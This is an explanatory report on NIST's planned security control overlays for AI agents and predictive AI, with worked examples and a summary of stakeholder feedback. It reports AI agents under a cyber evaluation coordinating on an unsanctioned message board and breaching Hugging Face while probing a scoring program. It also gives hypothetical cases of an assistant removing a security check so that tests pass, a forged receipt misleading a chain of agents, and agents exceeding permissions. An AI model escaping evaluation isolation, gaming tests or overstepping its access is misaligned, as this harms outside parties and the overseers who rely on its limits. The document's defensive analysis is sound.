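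NIST may deal with the rest in its incident response guidance, SP 800-61. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines for this work. Part B would cover both the hospital attack and the agent's unauthorized payment, although only the attacker intends harm.

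### The missing victims

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the Key Practices address agent developers and neglect the organizations that agents harm. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. None of the victims he names was training or evaluating an agent when it was affected.

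He also criticizes the monitoring advice, which covers the model, its software, the host computer and the network but not the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other systems. The receiving organization's logs are valuable evidence because the agent does not write them.

His company sells security services to such organizations, so he has an interest in the argument. The Key Practices partly cover outsiders by instructing developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if that party was not the agent's final target. But a victim depends on the developer to notice and report the incident. SP 800-53 offers little more. IR-06 requires reports to authorities that the organization names, and IR-04(08) covers sharing information with outside organizations that it must also name. A developer can name its suppliers and customers in advance, but it can't name a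 stranger whose server an agent may later attack.

Victims who are notified late may have already deleted the logs they need. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach and that Google took about four months to confirm another. Many organizations keep logs for 90 days. Under that rule, the Australian authorities would have had six days to secure their evidence, and the victims in Google's case would already have lost theirs. AU-11, Audit Record Retention, leaves the retention period blank, so an overlay could set a longer one. But the developer overlay would set it only for developers, and in these cases the victims needed a longer period too.

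## The overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems

NIST defines an AI agent system as one that can make decisions and take action on its own, with limited human supervision, to achieve complex goals. It can understand context, plan, adapt and execute tasks. In a multi-agent system, several agents coordinate their actions. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves a person to act on its answer, an agent can send an email or change a file itself.

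NIST's concept paper gives two examples of a single agent, an office copilot and a coding assistant. Digital Health Insights says both can act autonomously within a company's environment. The concept paper's example of a multi-agent system is one that processes expense claims. IR 8605D, the last volume in the January 2026 plan, is planned to cover both kinds of system. As of 2 December 2026, the project page listed no draft of it.

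Two other NIST consultations address questions this volume will have to answer. In January 2026, the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued a request for information on agent security. In February, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as software that takes instructions, fetches more information, has a model process it, may take an action and returns a response. The agent can fetch more information many times during one task, so nobody knows at the start which files and tools it will use.

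### A coding assistant

Suppose a company makes ticketing software for ferries. A programmer asks her coding assistant to find out why children are paying the adult fare. The assistant searches the code, changes two files, runs the tests and proposes to merge its changes into the main version, from which the company builds its product.

NIST has not chosen controls for this case, so the selection in the table is illustrative.

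| Question | Control or enhancement | Moderate baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity does the assistant use? | IA-02 Identification and Authentication (Organizational Users) | yes |
| | IA-09 Service Identification and Authentication | no |
| What may it read and change? | AC-06 Least Privilege | yes |
| | AC-06(08) Privilege Levels for Code Execution | no |
| Who approves a merge? | CM-03 Configuration Change Control | yes |
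| | CM-05(04) Dual Authorization | no |
| What do the logs show? | AU-03 Content of Audit Records | yes |
| | AU-10 Non-repudiation | no |
| How does the company undo a change? | CM-02(03) Retention of Previous Configurations | yes |
| | CP-10 System Recovery and Reconstitution | yes |

#### Identity

The easiest arrangement is to run the assistant on the programmer's laptop under her own account. IA-02 requires the company to identify each user uniquely and to link that identity to "processes acting on behalf of those users". This wording suits a text editor, which saves a file when its user tells it to. Running the assistant under the programmer's account would probably meet the requirement too, but the company's records would list everything the assistant did as her actions.

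In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agent identity, Fisher and Galluzzo warn against this arrangement. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. The closest control is IA-09, which requires services and applications to prove their identity before they communicate. IA-09 is not in any security baseline, so an organization that meets NIST's assumption of a moderate baseline may not have it, and the overlay would have to add it.

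Agents also log in differently from people. IA-02(01), which is in every security baseline, requires multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts. A person can combine a password with a fingerprint or a code on a phone, but an agent can't provide a fingerprint. Developers often give the agent an API key, a fixed string of characters that lets a program use a service. Fisher and Galluzzo object that anyone who obtains the key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

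They recommend short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. IA-05, Authenticator Management, has a blank for how often an organization must refresh each type of credential. NIST could fill it in for agents with "at the end of each task", which an assessor could check.

#### Access

An administrator can apply AC-06 to a payroll program by listing in advance the files the program needs. The ferry company cannot do this for its assistant, because the fault might be in the fare table, the discount rules or the code that reads dates of birth. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict.

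Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with access to everything that might be relevant may delete entire data sets or codebases. It may also find a forgotten password and use it to gain further access.

AC-06(08) prevents specified software from running with more privileges than its user has. But the programmer may be allowed to delete the main version of the code, and the assistant would then have the same right. The company could set a lower limit by letting the assistant read the code and write to a separate copy, but not access passwords, customer records or the live system.

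Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four layers in its response to CAISI: the model, its tools, the harness (the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its requests) and the environment in which everything runs. Anthropic argues that the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure can do. A web page that tricks the agent does much less harm in a closed test environment than on a laptop with stored passwords.

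This division suits SP 800-53, whose controls on access, isolation and network traffic apply to the harness and the environment. These controls also make an agent less useful. A company can tightly restrict an agent that does only one job, but a general-purpose assistant needs wider access.

#### Approval

CM-03 requires the company to review proposed changes and approve or reject them after considering their effects on security and privacy. It does not require the reviewer to be a person, or to be someone other than the proposer. If the assistant uses the programmer's account, and that account can approve merges, the assistant can approve its own work.

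CM-05(04) requires two approvals for the changes an organization specifies, and NIST's discussion refers to two qualified individuals. An overlay could add this enhancement for changes that agents make and require one approver to be a person who did not assign the task.

The company could also make the programmer approve every action. If the assistant took 300 actions a day and each approval took 20 seconds, she would spend 100 minutes a day on approvals and would probably stop reading what she approved. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to an attack in which someone sends a victim log-in requests until the victim approves one out of habit. A careful review of the finished change would take less time and might catch more.

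Anthropic recommends that users approve a plan before work starts and that agents pause before actions that are hard to undo. It also trains its models to ask when they are uncertain. On the most complex tasks, the models asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest tasks. These are the company's own figures, and it acknowledges that a model may not stop at the right moments. An assessor can check whether a merge requires two approvals, but no comparable standard exists for how often a model should ask for clarification.

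#### Logs

Under AU-03, a log must establish what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and the identity of the "individuals, subjects, or objects/entities" involved. This wording can cover an agent, provided the agent has its own identity. A useful record of the merge would name the programmer, the assistant, the model version and the reviewer.

AU-10, which is only in the high baseline, requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed an action. For an ordinary program, this evidence usually establishes who was responsible. But suppose the programmer asks the assistant only to correct children's fares, and it also removes a security check that was making a test fail. The log would correctly trace the removal to her request, although she had not asked for the check to be removed.

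Booth and colleagues therefore ask how agents could keep tamper-proof records of their intent as well as their actions. No control requires a record of intent, but every action passes through the harness, so the harness can at least record the instruction, the material the assistant read and each request the assistant made. AU-09, Protection of Audit Information, already implies that the company would have to store these logs where the assistant cannot change them.

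#### Undoing a change

CM-02(03) requires the company to keep earlier versions of its configuration so it can restore them. This works well for code but does not reverse what the assistant did elsewhere. For example, if the assistant tested its correction by refunding real passengers, restoring the old code would not recover the money.

Many agents also save notes for later. Suppose the assistant wrote down that everyone under 26 counts as a child. The company restores the code, but the next day the assistant reads its note and repeats the mistake. Anthropic warns that a false note can influence an agent long after its source is gone, whether an attacker planted it or the agent misunderstood something. NIST could include an agent's memory in the recorded configuration under CM-02, as it has proposed for model files in predictive AI. Restoring the previous version would then also remove the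 note.

### Open questions about identity and authority

Booth and colleagues ask far more questions than they answer, because their paper is meant to shape a future NCCoE project. The centre would build a working example from commercially available products and describe it in a practice guide. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses. NCCoE offers a summary of them on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and now accepts comments on a rolling basis.

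The project starts with agents inside an organization and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. It would cover the ferry company's coding assistant, but not a passenger's agent that visits the website to buy a ticket.

Existing technology solves part of the problem. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorization standard, an authorization server gives the assistant a token, so the programmer does not have to share her password. The token is a digital pass that can specify what its holder may do and when it expires. The code repository checks the token before it accepts a change, and the company can cancel the token without locking the programmer out. Traditional tokens often grant only broad permissions, such as write access to the whole repository. Fisher and Galluzzo point to newer specifications that allow narrower permissions, which might limit the assistant to two files.

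It is less clear how long an agent's identity should last. Booth and colleagues ask whether it should be fixed or depend on the task. A new identity for each task limits what an attacker can gain by stealing one, but it also makes it harder to notice when the same agent repeats a mistake.

Another unsolved problem is that an agent can infer sensitive information by combining documents it is allowed to read. Anthropic describes an agent without access to the personnel system that works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it was allowed to read. AC-03 and AC-06 would not stop it, because they govern access to each document, not what an agent can infer from them. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of such combined data and whether the user is authorized to see the result.

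They also ask how an agent could prove its authority for one specific action. A token proves that the assistant may write to the repository, but not that the programmer wanted this particular change. A reader commenting below the NIST blog post similarly objects that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

NIST can draft the overlay before it has all of these answers. The first version could require a separate identity for each agent and set a maximum lifetime for each agent's credentials, leaving the rest to later versions.

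### Expense claims and several agents

A hypothetical touring theatre uses three agents to process expense claims. The reader agent extracts the details from receipts, the checker compares them with the travel rules, and the payer sends the money. The rules allow $200 a night for a hotel unless the finance office has approved more.

Someone submits a forged hotel receipt for $900, with small print stating that the finance office approved the amount. The reader reports a one-night stay for $900, "approved by finance". The checker sees the approval and passes the claim, and the payer pays because the checker passed it.

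Anthropic calls this problem trust escalation. An agent is likely to trust a message from another agent more than raw text from outside. The approval on the receipt was only the actor's assertion, but in the reader's report it looked like a fact from the theatre's own records.

#### Authentication between agents

IA-09 would require the reader to prove its identity to the checker. SC-08(01), which is in the moderate baseline, calls for cryptographic protection of messages in transit. With both in place, an outsider could not pose as the reader or alter its report. Neither would stop the actor, because the false report came from the reader itself.

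The checker has to verify the approval in the finance office's own records. It should trust the reader's report no more than it trusts the receipt, in line with NIST's assumption in SA-08(09) that a compound component is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part.

Fixed message formats would help too, because they are easier to validate than the ordinary language agents usually use to communicate. The theatre could limit the reader's messages to the claimant, date, category and amount, and software could reject anything else under SI-10. The reader would then have no field in which to pass on a false approval, although the actor could still forge a receipt for $190.

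Permissions raise a related question. Suppose a fourth agent coordinates the other three and has the right to make payments. Anthropic asks what an agent inherits when another agent delegates a task to it, and whether it may pass the credentials on. If the coordinator simply shared its credentials, the reader could make payments, although it handles documents that anyone might have forged. A safer rule is

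delegate's rights = delegator's rights ∩ rights allowed for the delegate's role

where ∩ means the rights that appear in both sets. The reader's role does not include payments, so it cannot make them, whichever agent gives it work. Fisher and Galluzzo mention specifications still in development that would carry such limits along a chain of agents, so that authority shrinks with each step.

#### Separation of duties on one model

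AC-05, Separation of Duties, is in the moderate baseline. It requires an organization to identify the "duties of individuals" that need separation and to set access rights to match. In an office, for example, the clerk who checks a claim would not also pay it. The theatre has given each agent its own account, so it might pass an assessment if the assessor accepts agents in place of individuals.

The protection is weaker than it looks if all the agents run on the same language model, because they may misread the same receipt in the same way. Suppose the theatre has two agents examine each original receipt, and each misses 5% of the forgeries. If p is the rate at which one agent misses them and ρ is the correlation between the two agents' errors, then

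P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the agents' errors were independent (ρ = 0), both would miss 2.5 of 1,000 forged receipts on average. With a correlation of 0.6, both would miss 31. If they always made the same errors (ρ = 1), both would miss 50, as many as one agent would miss alone.

Using a different model for the second check should reduce the correlation, although models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses. The theatre doesn't need a model to check the hotel limit. A few lines of ordinary code can compare $900 with $200, and small print on a receipt cannot change the result.

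NIST explains in the discussion of AC-05 that separation of duties reduces the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". Two clerks who plan to steal together must trust each other, and both risk dismissal. Copies of one model don't face these deterrents, so an overlay cannot rely on them to keep each other in check.

#### Errors that spread

The checker might save the actor's claim as a precedent and note that finance approves expensive hotels. If it handles 40 expense claims a day and four exceed the hotel limit, it could wrongly pass 20 in a five-day week. A second agent that relied on the checker's notes would agree with it. Anthropic warns of this kind of false consensus, in which one compromised agent influences the others and a single failure spreads through the whole system.

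CP-10(02), which is in the moderate baseline, requires a way to recover transactions in systems such as databases. This could restore the theatre's accounts but not get the money back from a hotel guest. The theatre would do better to hold payments for a day and have software stop the payer if the total is unusually high.

To find the 20 claims afterwards, the theatre has to know which decisions relied on the false note. AU-03(01), also in the moderate baseline, has a blank for additional information to include in the logs. NIST could fill in the blank with "the sources of each agent's decision", and an assessor could then ask to see those sources.

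Several agents can also be safer than one. In the theatre's system, one agent reads untrusted documents, including receipts, but cannot make payments. A separate agent makes the payments without seeing the receipts. Anthropic notes that this kind of isolation limits the damage any one agent can do. The benefit lasts only as long as the theatre restricts what the agents can pass to each other.

### The breach of Hugging Face

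The controls can be tested against a real case, the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The case involved agents under evaluation rather than a business system. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

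METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents were taking part in a test of their cyber abilities. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

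Several existing controls bear on these events.

| Part of the incident | Control or enhancement | Moderate baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents exchanged messages and files | AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement | yes |
| | SC-04 Information in Shared System Resources | yes |
| | SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis | no |
| Agents attacked an outside company | SC-07(05) Deny by Default — Allow by Exception | yes |
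| | SC-07(09) Restrict Threatening Outgoing Communications Traffic | no |
| OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended | SI-04(04) Inbound and Outbound Communications Traffic | yes |
| | AU-06(03) Correlate Audit Record Repositories | yes |

SC-04 requires an organization to prevent unintended transfers of information through resources that several users or programs share. SC-07(05) requires it to block network connections unless someone has allowed them. Both are ordinary requirements, so the catalogue already had relevant controls. The problem is more likely how strictly developers apply them to their own test systems, where the agent itself is looking for gaps.

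In NIST's discussion of CA-08, the penetration testing control, all parties agree on rules of engagement before a test begins. This older approach assumes that testers can be held to the rules, which may not be true of an agent. Human testers can sign the rules and face consequences if they attack the wrong company. An agent can receive the rules as an instruction, but the developer still needs technical limits in case it does not follow them.

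No control obviously addresses the agents' uninstructed coordination. NIST's discussion of AC-05 implies that it does not cover collusion. AC-02(12), Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage, concerns the use of an individual account, but an agent's activity may look normal until it is compared with that of hundreds of others. PM-12 requires an insider threat programme, but NIST designed it for employees, whose personnel records can contain warning signs.

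AU-06(03) is probably the most useful for detection, because it requires organizations to compare logs from different places. Somebody still has to decide what forbidden coordination looks like, because the agents in the theatre's expense system are supposed to exchange messages all day.

NIST could use CA-09, Internal System Connections, to require organizations to list the permitted connections between agents and treat every other exchange as a violation. This rule would cover an unsanctioned message board, but not agents that reach the same plan separately, as copies of one model with the same task might, because they would exchange no messages.

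The Key Practices of October 2026 would classify the agents' actions as a control incident if nobody had instructed the agents to take them, but the Key Practices add no control to SP 800-53.

### What respondents asked NIST for

CAISI published its request for information in the Federal Register (2026) on 8 January, with responses due by 9 March. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security concerns hold back their adoption. Most respondents also thought established security principles were still relevant but needed adapting.

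*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a survey for the Technology Policy Institute, counts over 80 substantive comments. The most common request was that NIST add material on agents to its existing frameworks, including SP 800-53, rather than create a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi were among those who asked for this. IR 8605D is supposed to provide roughly that. However, large companies that already follow the existing frameworks also have the most to lose from a new one.

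Anthropic wants NIST to begin with definitions. Its central case is an agent that does harm while staying within its permissions, even though nobody has attacked or misused it. For example, a user asks an agent to "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only that person's emails from the last month. The agent deletes both groups in full. Anthropic points out that NIST's attack taxonomy, AI 800-1 and SP 800-218A all omit this kind of failure. The Hugging Face breach only partly fits this case, because the agents involved broke into another company's systems.

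Anthropic's other main request is for standard ways to measure agent security, so that a bank, for instance, could test how well an agent resists prompt injection in the bank's own setting. It advises NIST not to prescribe security patterns for communication between agents yet, because developers are still trying out very different designs. NIST could follow this advice in the multi-agent part of the overlay by requiring a result, such as a verifiable identity for every agent, and describing possible designs only in the discussion.

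The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of AI developers, also calls the field "nascent" and says agents are hard to evaluate, but treats this as a reason for rigorous guidance. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, expects the public and companies to adopt agents more readily once the deeper problems of security and trustworthiness are addressed.

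Cybersecurity Dive reports that TechNet, a trade association, asked for practical guidance, real-world testing and alignment with existing risk frameworks. BSA, another trade association, said the guidance should cover threats unique to agents, including the way they switch between tools, which makes a fixed policy hard to enforce. An overlay that relied on a fixed list of permissions for each agent would have this problem.

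Other respondents had more specific requests, as Wallsten and Oh Lam report:

- Perplexity and CrowdStrike want at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model.
- Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, prefers virtual machines to containers. Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there could let an agent out.
- Docusign wants a person to approve consequential actions. Its example is an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.
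- Okta wants organizations to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) belongs to the same group of submissions on agent identity.
- Researchers at Princeton argue that critical infrastructure needs agents with a reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. At 1,000 tasks a day, that is the difference between one failure every day and one every 100 days.

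No control in SP 800-53 sets a reliability figure for agents. An organization could include one in its quality metrics under SA-15(01).

Some of these requests would also benefit the companies that made them. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several respondents promote their own approach to agent identity as the foundation for everyone else's. If NIST chose one, other companies would have to build for it, and courts, insurers and government buyers might come to expect it even though the standard was voluntary. ACT, an association of app developers, says that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small firms. For example, a ferry company with six programmers could probably give its coding assistant a separate account and a short-lived token, but might not be able to afford a full identity system for agents.

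## Stakeholder feedback and the state of the project

NIST's request for information on agent security drew hundreds of written responses, and several respondents published theirs. Feedback on the overlays is much harder to find. NIST has gathered it mainly through email, a Slack channel and workshops, and the 2 December 2026 version of the project page did not include a collection of comments.

### How NIST asked for feedback

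In August 2025, NIST invited comments on the concept paper and its proposed action plan. People could email the project or join its Slack channel. NIST announced the channel to followers of the Cyber AI Profile, its guide to applying the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and called the overlay group a subgroup of that community. The two projects have shared workshops since then, so readers can easily mistake comments on one for comments on the other.

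The next opportunity was a one-hour webinar that NIST (2025) held on 25 September. Because so many people attended, NIST muted all microphones and took questions in writing.

The annotated outline for predictive AI came out on 8 January 2026, six days before the second Cyber AI Profile workshop. In the agenda, NIST (2026) gave the overlays one of four afternoon discussion tracks. Written comments that arrived by 13 February could influence the first full draft, and NIST promised further chances to comment on later drafts. It asked reviewers about

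- the planned volumes and their timetable;
- the method, including the plan to revise earlier volumes as later ones take shape;
- the assumption that organizations have implemented the moderate baseline;
- the revised scenarios for predictive AI;
- the structure and level of detail;
- the selected controls and any gaps.

The slides for the event, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), break these topics into about 20 questions. Participants discussed them in three 65-minute rounds, held only in person, and NIST prohibited recording. Anyone who could not attend could still send an email or discuss the outline in the Slack channel.

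### What the public record contains

NIST published the questions, but the answers are mostly missing. The official account of the workshop, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), appeared in August 2026 as NIST IR 8607. It lists themes such as governance, AI attack surfaces and the need for consistent terms. Its abstract presents these as themes of a discussion about the Profile, and mentions the overlays only as a project on which NIST gave an update.

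In a blog post on the same workshop, NIST counts more than 1,400 comments from the event and the public comment period. Those comments also concern the Profile, as do the submissions of the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, both groups support the Profile as a way to help organizations manage AI risks. Their support suggests demand for NIST guidance on AI security, but it does not show whether they would choose the same controls as NIST or accept its assumptions about the reader.

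The agent overlay has a better record of feedback. In May 2026, NIST said it had received over 500 responses on agent security and that they would inform the overlay. In its survey, the Technology Policy Institute counted only a little over 80 substantive comments, so the larger total probably includes many short ones.

For the other overlays, the main evidence is the questions NIST chose to ask, the changes it made afterwards, and comments on the Profile that raised related points.

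### Must users have the moderate baseline?

In January, NIST assumed that an organization had already implemented the moderate baseline of SP 800-53B. It asked workshop participants whether that baseline captures the risks of AI systems, whether it might constrain innovation or miss new risks, and what alternatives NIST could consider.

The assumption keeps the overlay short and suits federal agencies with moderate-impact systems, which need the baseline anyway. Assessors also know where to start.

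A small company is in a different position. Suppose a chain of four bakeries uses a predictive model to decide how much bread to bake, and employs one part-time technician. The moderate baseline contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements. If the technician spent half an hour comparing each one with the company's own safeguards, she would need almost 150 hours before she could start on the eleven entries on AI. The system would probably rate low rather than moderate under FIPS 199 anyway, because a wrong forecast only leaves the company with some stale bread.

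NIST reports a related concern from participants in the Profile discussions, who wanted resources for implementation and for managing risk across an organization, especially for smaller organizations and those overwhelmed by the adoption of AI. This supports dropping the assumption only indirectly, because the participants were asking for more help and were discussing a different document.

By May, NIST's slides no longer listed the moderate baseline among the assumptions. NIST now assumed that an organization had used, or was familiar with, the SP 800-53 controls and the Risk Management Framework, its general process for managing security risk. It also expected the organization to have selected and implemented controls for its ordinary IT. NIST didn't explain the change in the slides, but it had promised in the outline to revisit the assumption after feedback, so feedback is a plausible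 explanation. The slides are brief, though, and the baseline could return in the full draft.

The weaker assumption admits more organizations, but some of them may lack the controls that the overlay builds on. The bakery's technician may be familiar with SC-07, Boundary Protection, without having implemented it. If the overlay lists only SC-07(10), on preventing exfiltration, she would be adding an enhancement to a control she does not have. NIST could solve this by naming the base controls on which the overlay's entries depend. The eleven entries in the outline include seven enhancements, which depend on only six base controls: SA-11, SA-15, SC-05, SC-07, SI-03 and SI-04. A small company could feasibly check six controls. Doing so would not make the rest of its network safe, and an attacker who could log in as the technician could still replace the model, so the overlay would need to warn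 readers that it covers only part of the security they need.

### Do the use cases match how organizations use AI?

NIST asked participants what they thought of its decision to combine four predictive AI scenarios into two. Because its guidance usually avoids very prescriptive use cases, it also asked what purpose real examples should serve in an overlay. It suggested that they might clarify what a control is for, show where the overlay's scope ends, or illustrate the trade-offs between risks.

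An example can also make the overlay seem to apply to fewer systems than it does. A hospital that predicts how many beds it will need next week may not recognize its own situation in scenarios about machine maintenance or recruitment. It still has training data to protect and a model that someone could tamper with, so most of the same controls apply. A few sentences on which features of a scenario matter, such as whether outsiders supply the data, would help the hospital more than a third scenario.

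The division between types of AI may be harder to maintain. A housing association that receives a report of a leaking pipe might use a predictive model to rank its urgency, a language model to draft a reply to the tenant, and an agent to book a plumber. That one repair would involve three of NIST's use cases and, on the current plan, three volumes. NIST intends organizations to combine overlays, but two of them could recommend different values for the same blank in a control. CNSS names the officials who settle conflicts between its overlays. NIST's instructions for using the AI overlays are still placeholders, and they would be a good place for a rule on conflicts.

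The order of the volumes also affects how well the project matches current use. At the January workshop, participants said the Profile needed more examples of agents and asked for use cases in areas such as operational technology. NIST's plan that month put the agent volume last. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who presents the project, expected a draft on agents shortly after the one on predictive AI, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*. She gave no dates for the volumes on generative AI and developers. NIST may therefore have moved agents ahead of them, although its May slides still listed the volumes in the old order.

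### How much detail should an overlay contain?

An overlay has several kinds of reader. NIST asked whether its level of detail suited policymakers, implementers or assessors, and which information they valued most:

- the reason for including a control;
- advice on tailoring it;
- examples of implementation;
- the link to attacks and mitigations in NIST's taxonomy.

It also asked what implementers still lacked, and suggested the life cycle of models, the origin and drift of data, and human oversight as possible gaps. Data drift means that new data gradually become different from the data the model was trained on.

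The main argument against detailed guidance is that the technology changes quickly and the guidance goes out of date, which is why participants in the Profile discussions asked NIST not to make it too specific. Workshop participants also asked for implementation resources. NIST can meet both requests by keeping the Profile general and putting the detail in the overlays, which it describes as focused on implementation. It can also revise one overlay volume without reissuing the Profile.

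Some kinds of detail in an overlay stay useful longer than others. Suppose NIST told organizations to check model files with a particular scanner. The advice would become useless if developers moved to a file format the scanner could not read. An instruction to check every new model file before loading it would still apply, and an assessor could still test it. According to Washington Technology, Pillitteri accepts that NIST's standards cannot keep pace with AI. She says the guidance is meant to help organizations add to their existing security and is "not a rip and replace".

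The outline for the predictive AI overlay lists 48 unfinished candidates, which NIST calls "parking lot" controls. Adding all of them to the eleven worked entries would bring the total to 59. NIST asked whether the list was too long, too short or about right, and whether there was a "magic number" of controls at which an overlay stays usable. MITRE identified 100 controls that AI may affect, but its count covers AI systems of all kinds.

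A shorter list is easier to use, but readers may assume that omitted controls do not matter. Assigning priorities to the controls would help more. NIST reports in the workshop slides that chief information security officers are already very busy and could benefit from prioritization. The Profile draft ranks its outcomes by priority, and SP 800-218A, the guide for AI developers, assigns a priority to each task. The overlay outline has no priority field. If NIST added one, the bakery's technician could start with a few controls and leave the rest for later.

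### Does AI need new controls?

NIST chose overlays partly because it expects AI systems to need largely the same controls as other software. The Cybersecurity Coalition took a similar position in its comments on the concept paper for the Profile. It argued that advances in AI do not in themselves require organizations to fundamentally change how they approach cybersecurity, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law.

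NIST asked workshop participants whether they had encountered AI risks that the SP 800-53 catalogue does not address well and, if so, whether the remedy should go in the overlay, the catalogue or a separate resource. It also asked how it could keep the catalogue stable while the risks change quickly.

The strongest candidates for a new control concern the behaviour of models. For example, none of the controls NIST listed against model poisoning clearly requires an organization to test a model's answers, and no control requires a record of what an agent was trying to do. To make such measures binding, NIST would have to reword a requirement in the overlay or write a new one.

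Stability is a good reason to try a new requirement in an overlay first, because a mistake there affects only those who adopted the overlay. CNSS planned something similar for the extensions in its Privacy Overlay.

Speed is a weaker reason. More than 15 months after the concept paper, the project page still had no full draft of any of the AI overlays. NIST added its controls on software patches to the catalogue much faster in 2025, only 36 days after opening them to comment, but it had expedited the comment period, so the case may not be typical.

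### Which changes came from feedback

NIST has changed its plans several times and has credited feedback for only some of the changes.

| Change | Date | Reason NIST gives |
|---|---|---|
| Write SP 800-53 overlays for AI | August 2025 | Feedback at a Cyber AI Profile workshop |
| Issue drafts one use case at a time | After the concept paper | Feedback |
| Reduce the predictive AI scenarios from four to two | January 2026 | None in the outline |
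| Put single and multi-agent systems in one volume | January 2026 | None in the outline |
| Omit the moderate baseline from the listed assumptions | May 2026 | None in the slides |

The second entry comes from the FAQ on the project's website, where NIST writes "Based on feedback" without explaining who asked for what. Feedback may well have prompted the later changes too. Without seeing the comments, nobody outside the project can tell whether NIST adopted a common view, followed one persuasive participant or changed its own mind.

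A short table of comments and responses would fix this. It would also let those who disagree with a decision respond to the reason for it. At present, a federal agency that wants the moderate baseline back cannot do so, because NIST has not stated its reason for removing it.

### The schedule

The US government's fiscal year 2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. NIST set itself a series of dates within it.

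| Plan | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First public draft, for one use case | Early fiscal 2026 | An annotated outline in January 2026 |
| Public workshop | October to December 2025 | Workshop on 14 January 2026 |
| Drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A (predictive AI) | By the end of June 2026 | Neither on the project page on 2 December 2026 |
| Draft for predictive AI, as announced in May | Summer 2026 | Not on the project page on 2 December 2026 |
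| Draft for agents, as announced in May | Late summer to early autumn 2026 | Not on the project page on 2 December 2026 |
| Final versions of all volumes | 2027, if resources allow | Still open |

The workshop was two weeks late. The outline arrived early enough in the fiscal year to be roughly on time, but it was a discussion draft with most of its controls still unwritten. By 2 December, the first two volumes were five months behind the January plan.

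Pillitteri's dates in May already allowed some slippage, since most of the summer falls after June. She said that speed was a priority of the administration and that NIST was changing how it develops its standards. NIST was issuing the drafts in sequence, she said, so that it could publish something quickly, learn from the responses and revise. This plan depends heavily on the first volume, IR 8605, which is to contain the assumptions that all the others share. Until people can comment on it, NIST's other authors have to build on assumptions that may change.

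The May slides also include the label "Planned for 2026 - early 2027", but it is unclear which volumes the label covers. NIST could still finish the volumes in 2027. If it allowed two months for comments on each volume and needed four more to revise and approve it, NIST would have to release the last draft by the end of June 2027. It could meet that date by working on several volumes at once, but would then have less time to apply lessons from one to the next.

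The delay affects organizations that want to use the overlays now. A company that builds its own controls from the January outline may have to redo some of the work, because the full draft may have different assumptions and more controls. Waiting is also risky, since the company's model is already in use. The safest course is probably to start with measures that any version of the overlay is likely to include, such as restricting who can replace the model and recording which version is approved.

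### From COSAiS to COSIS

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST attributes the change to the Executive Order on Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which directs executive departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI".

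The order applies to official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Statutes therefore keep the old term, and an agency that quotes a statute may have to use both terms in the same document. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which issued the request for information on agents, also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

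Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities in most fields, but under the order the term also covers a model that predicts when a pump will fail. A factory manager who sees the new title could easily conclude that the overlays are for a few leading AI companies.

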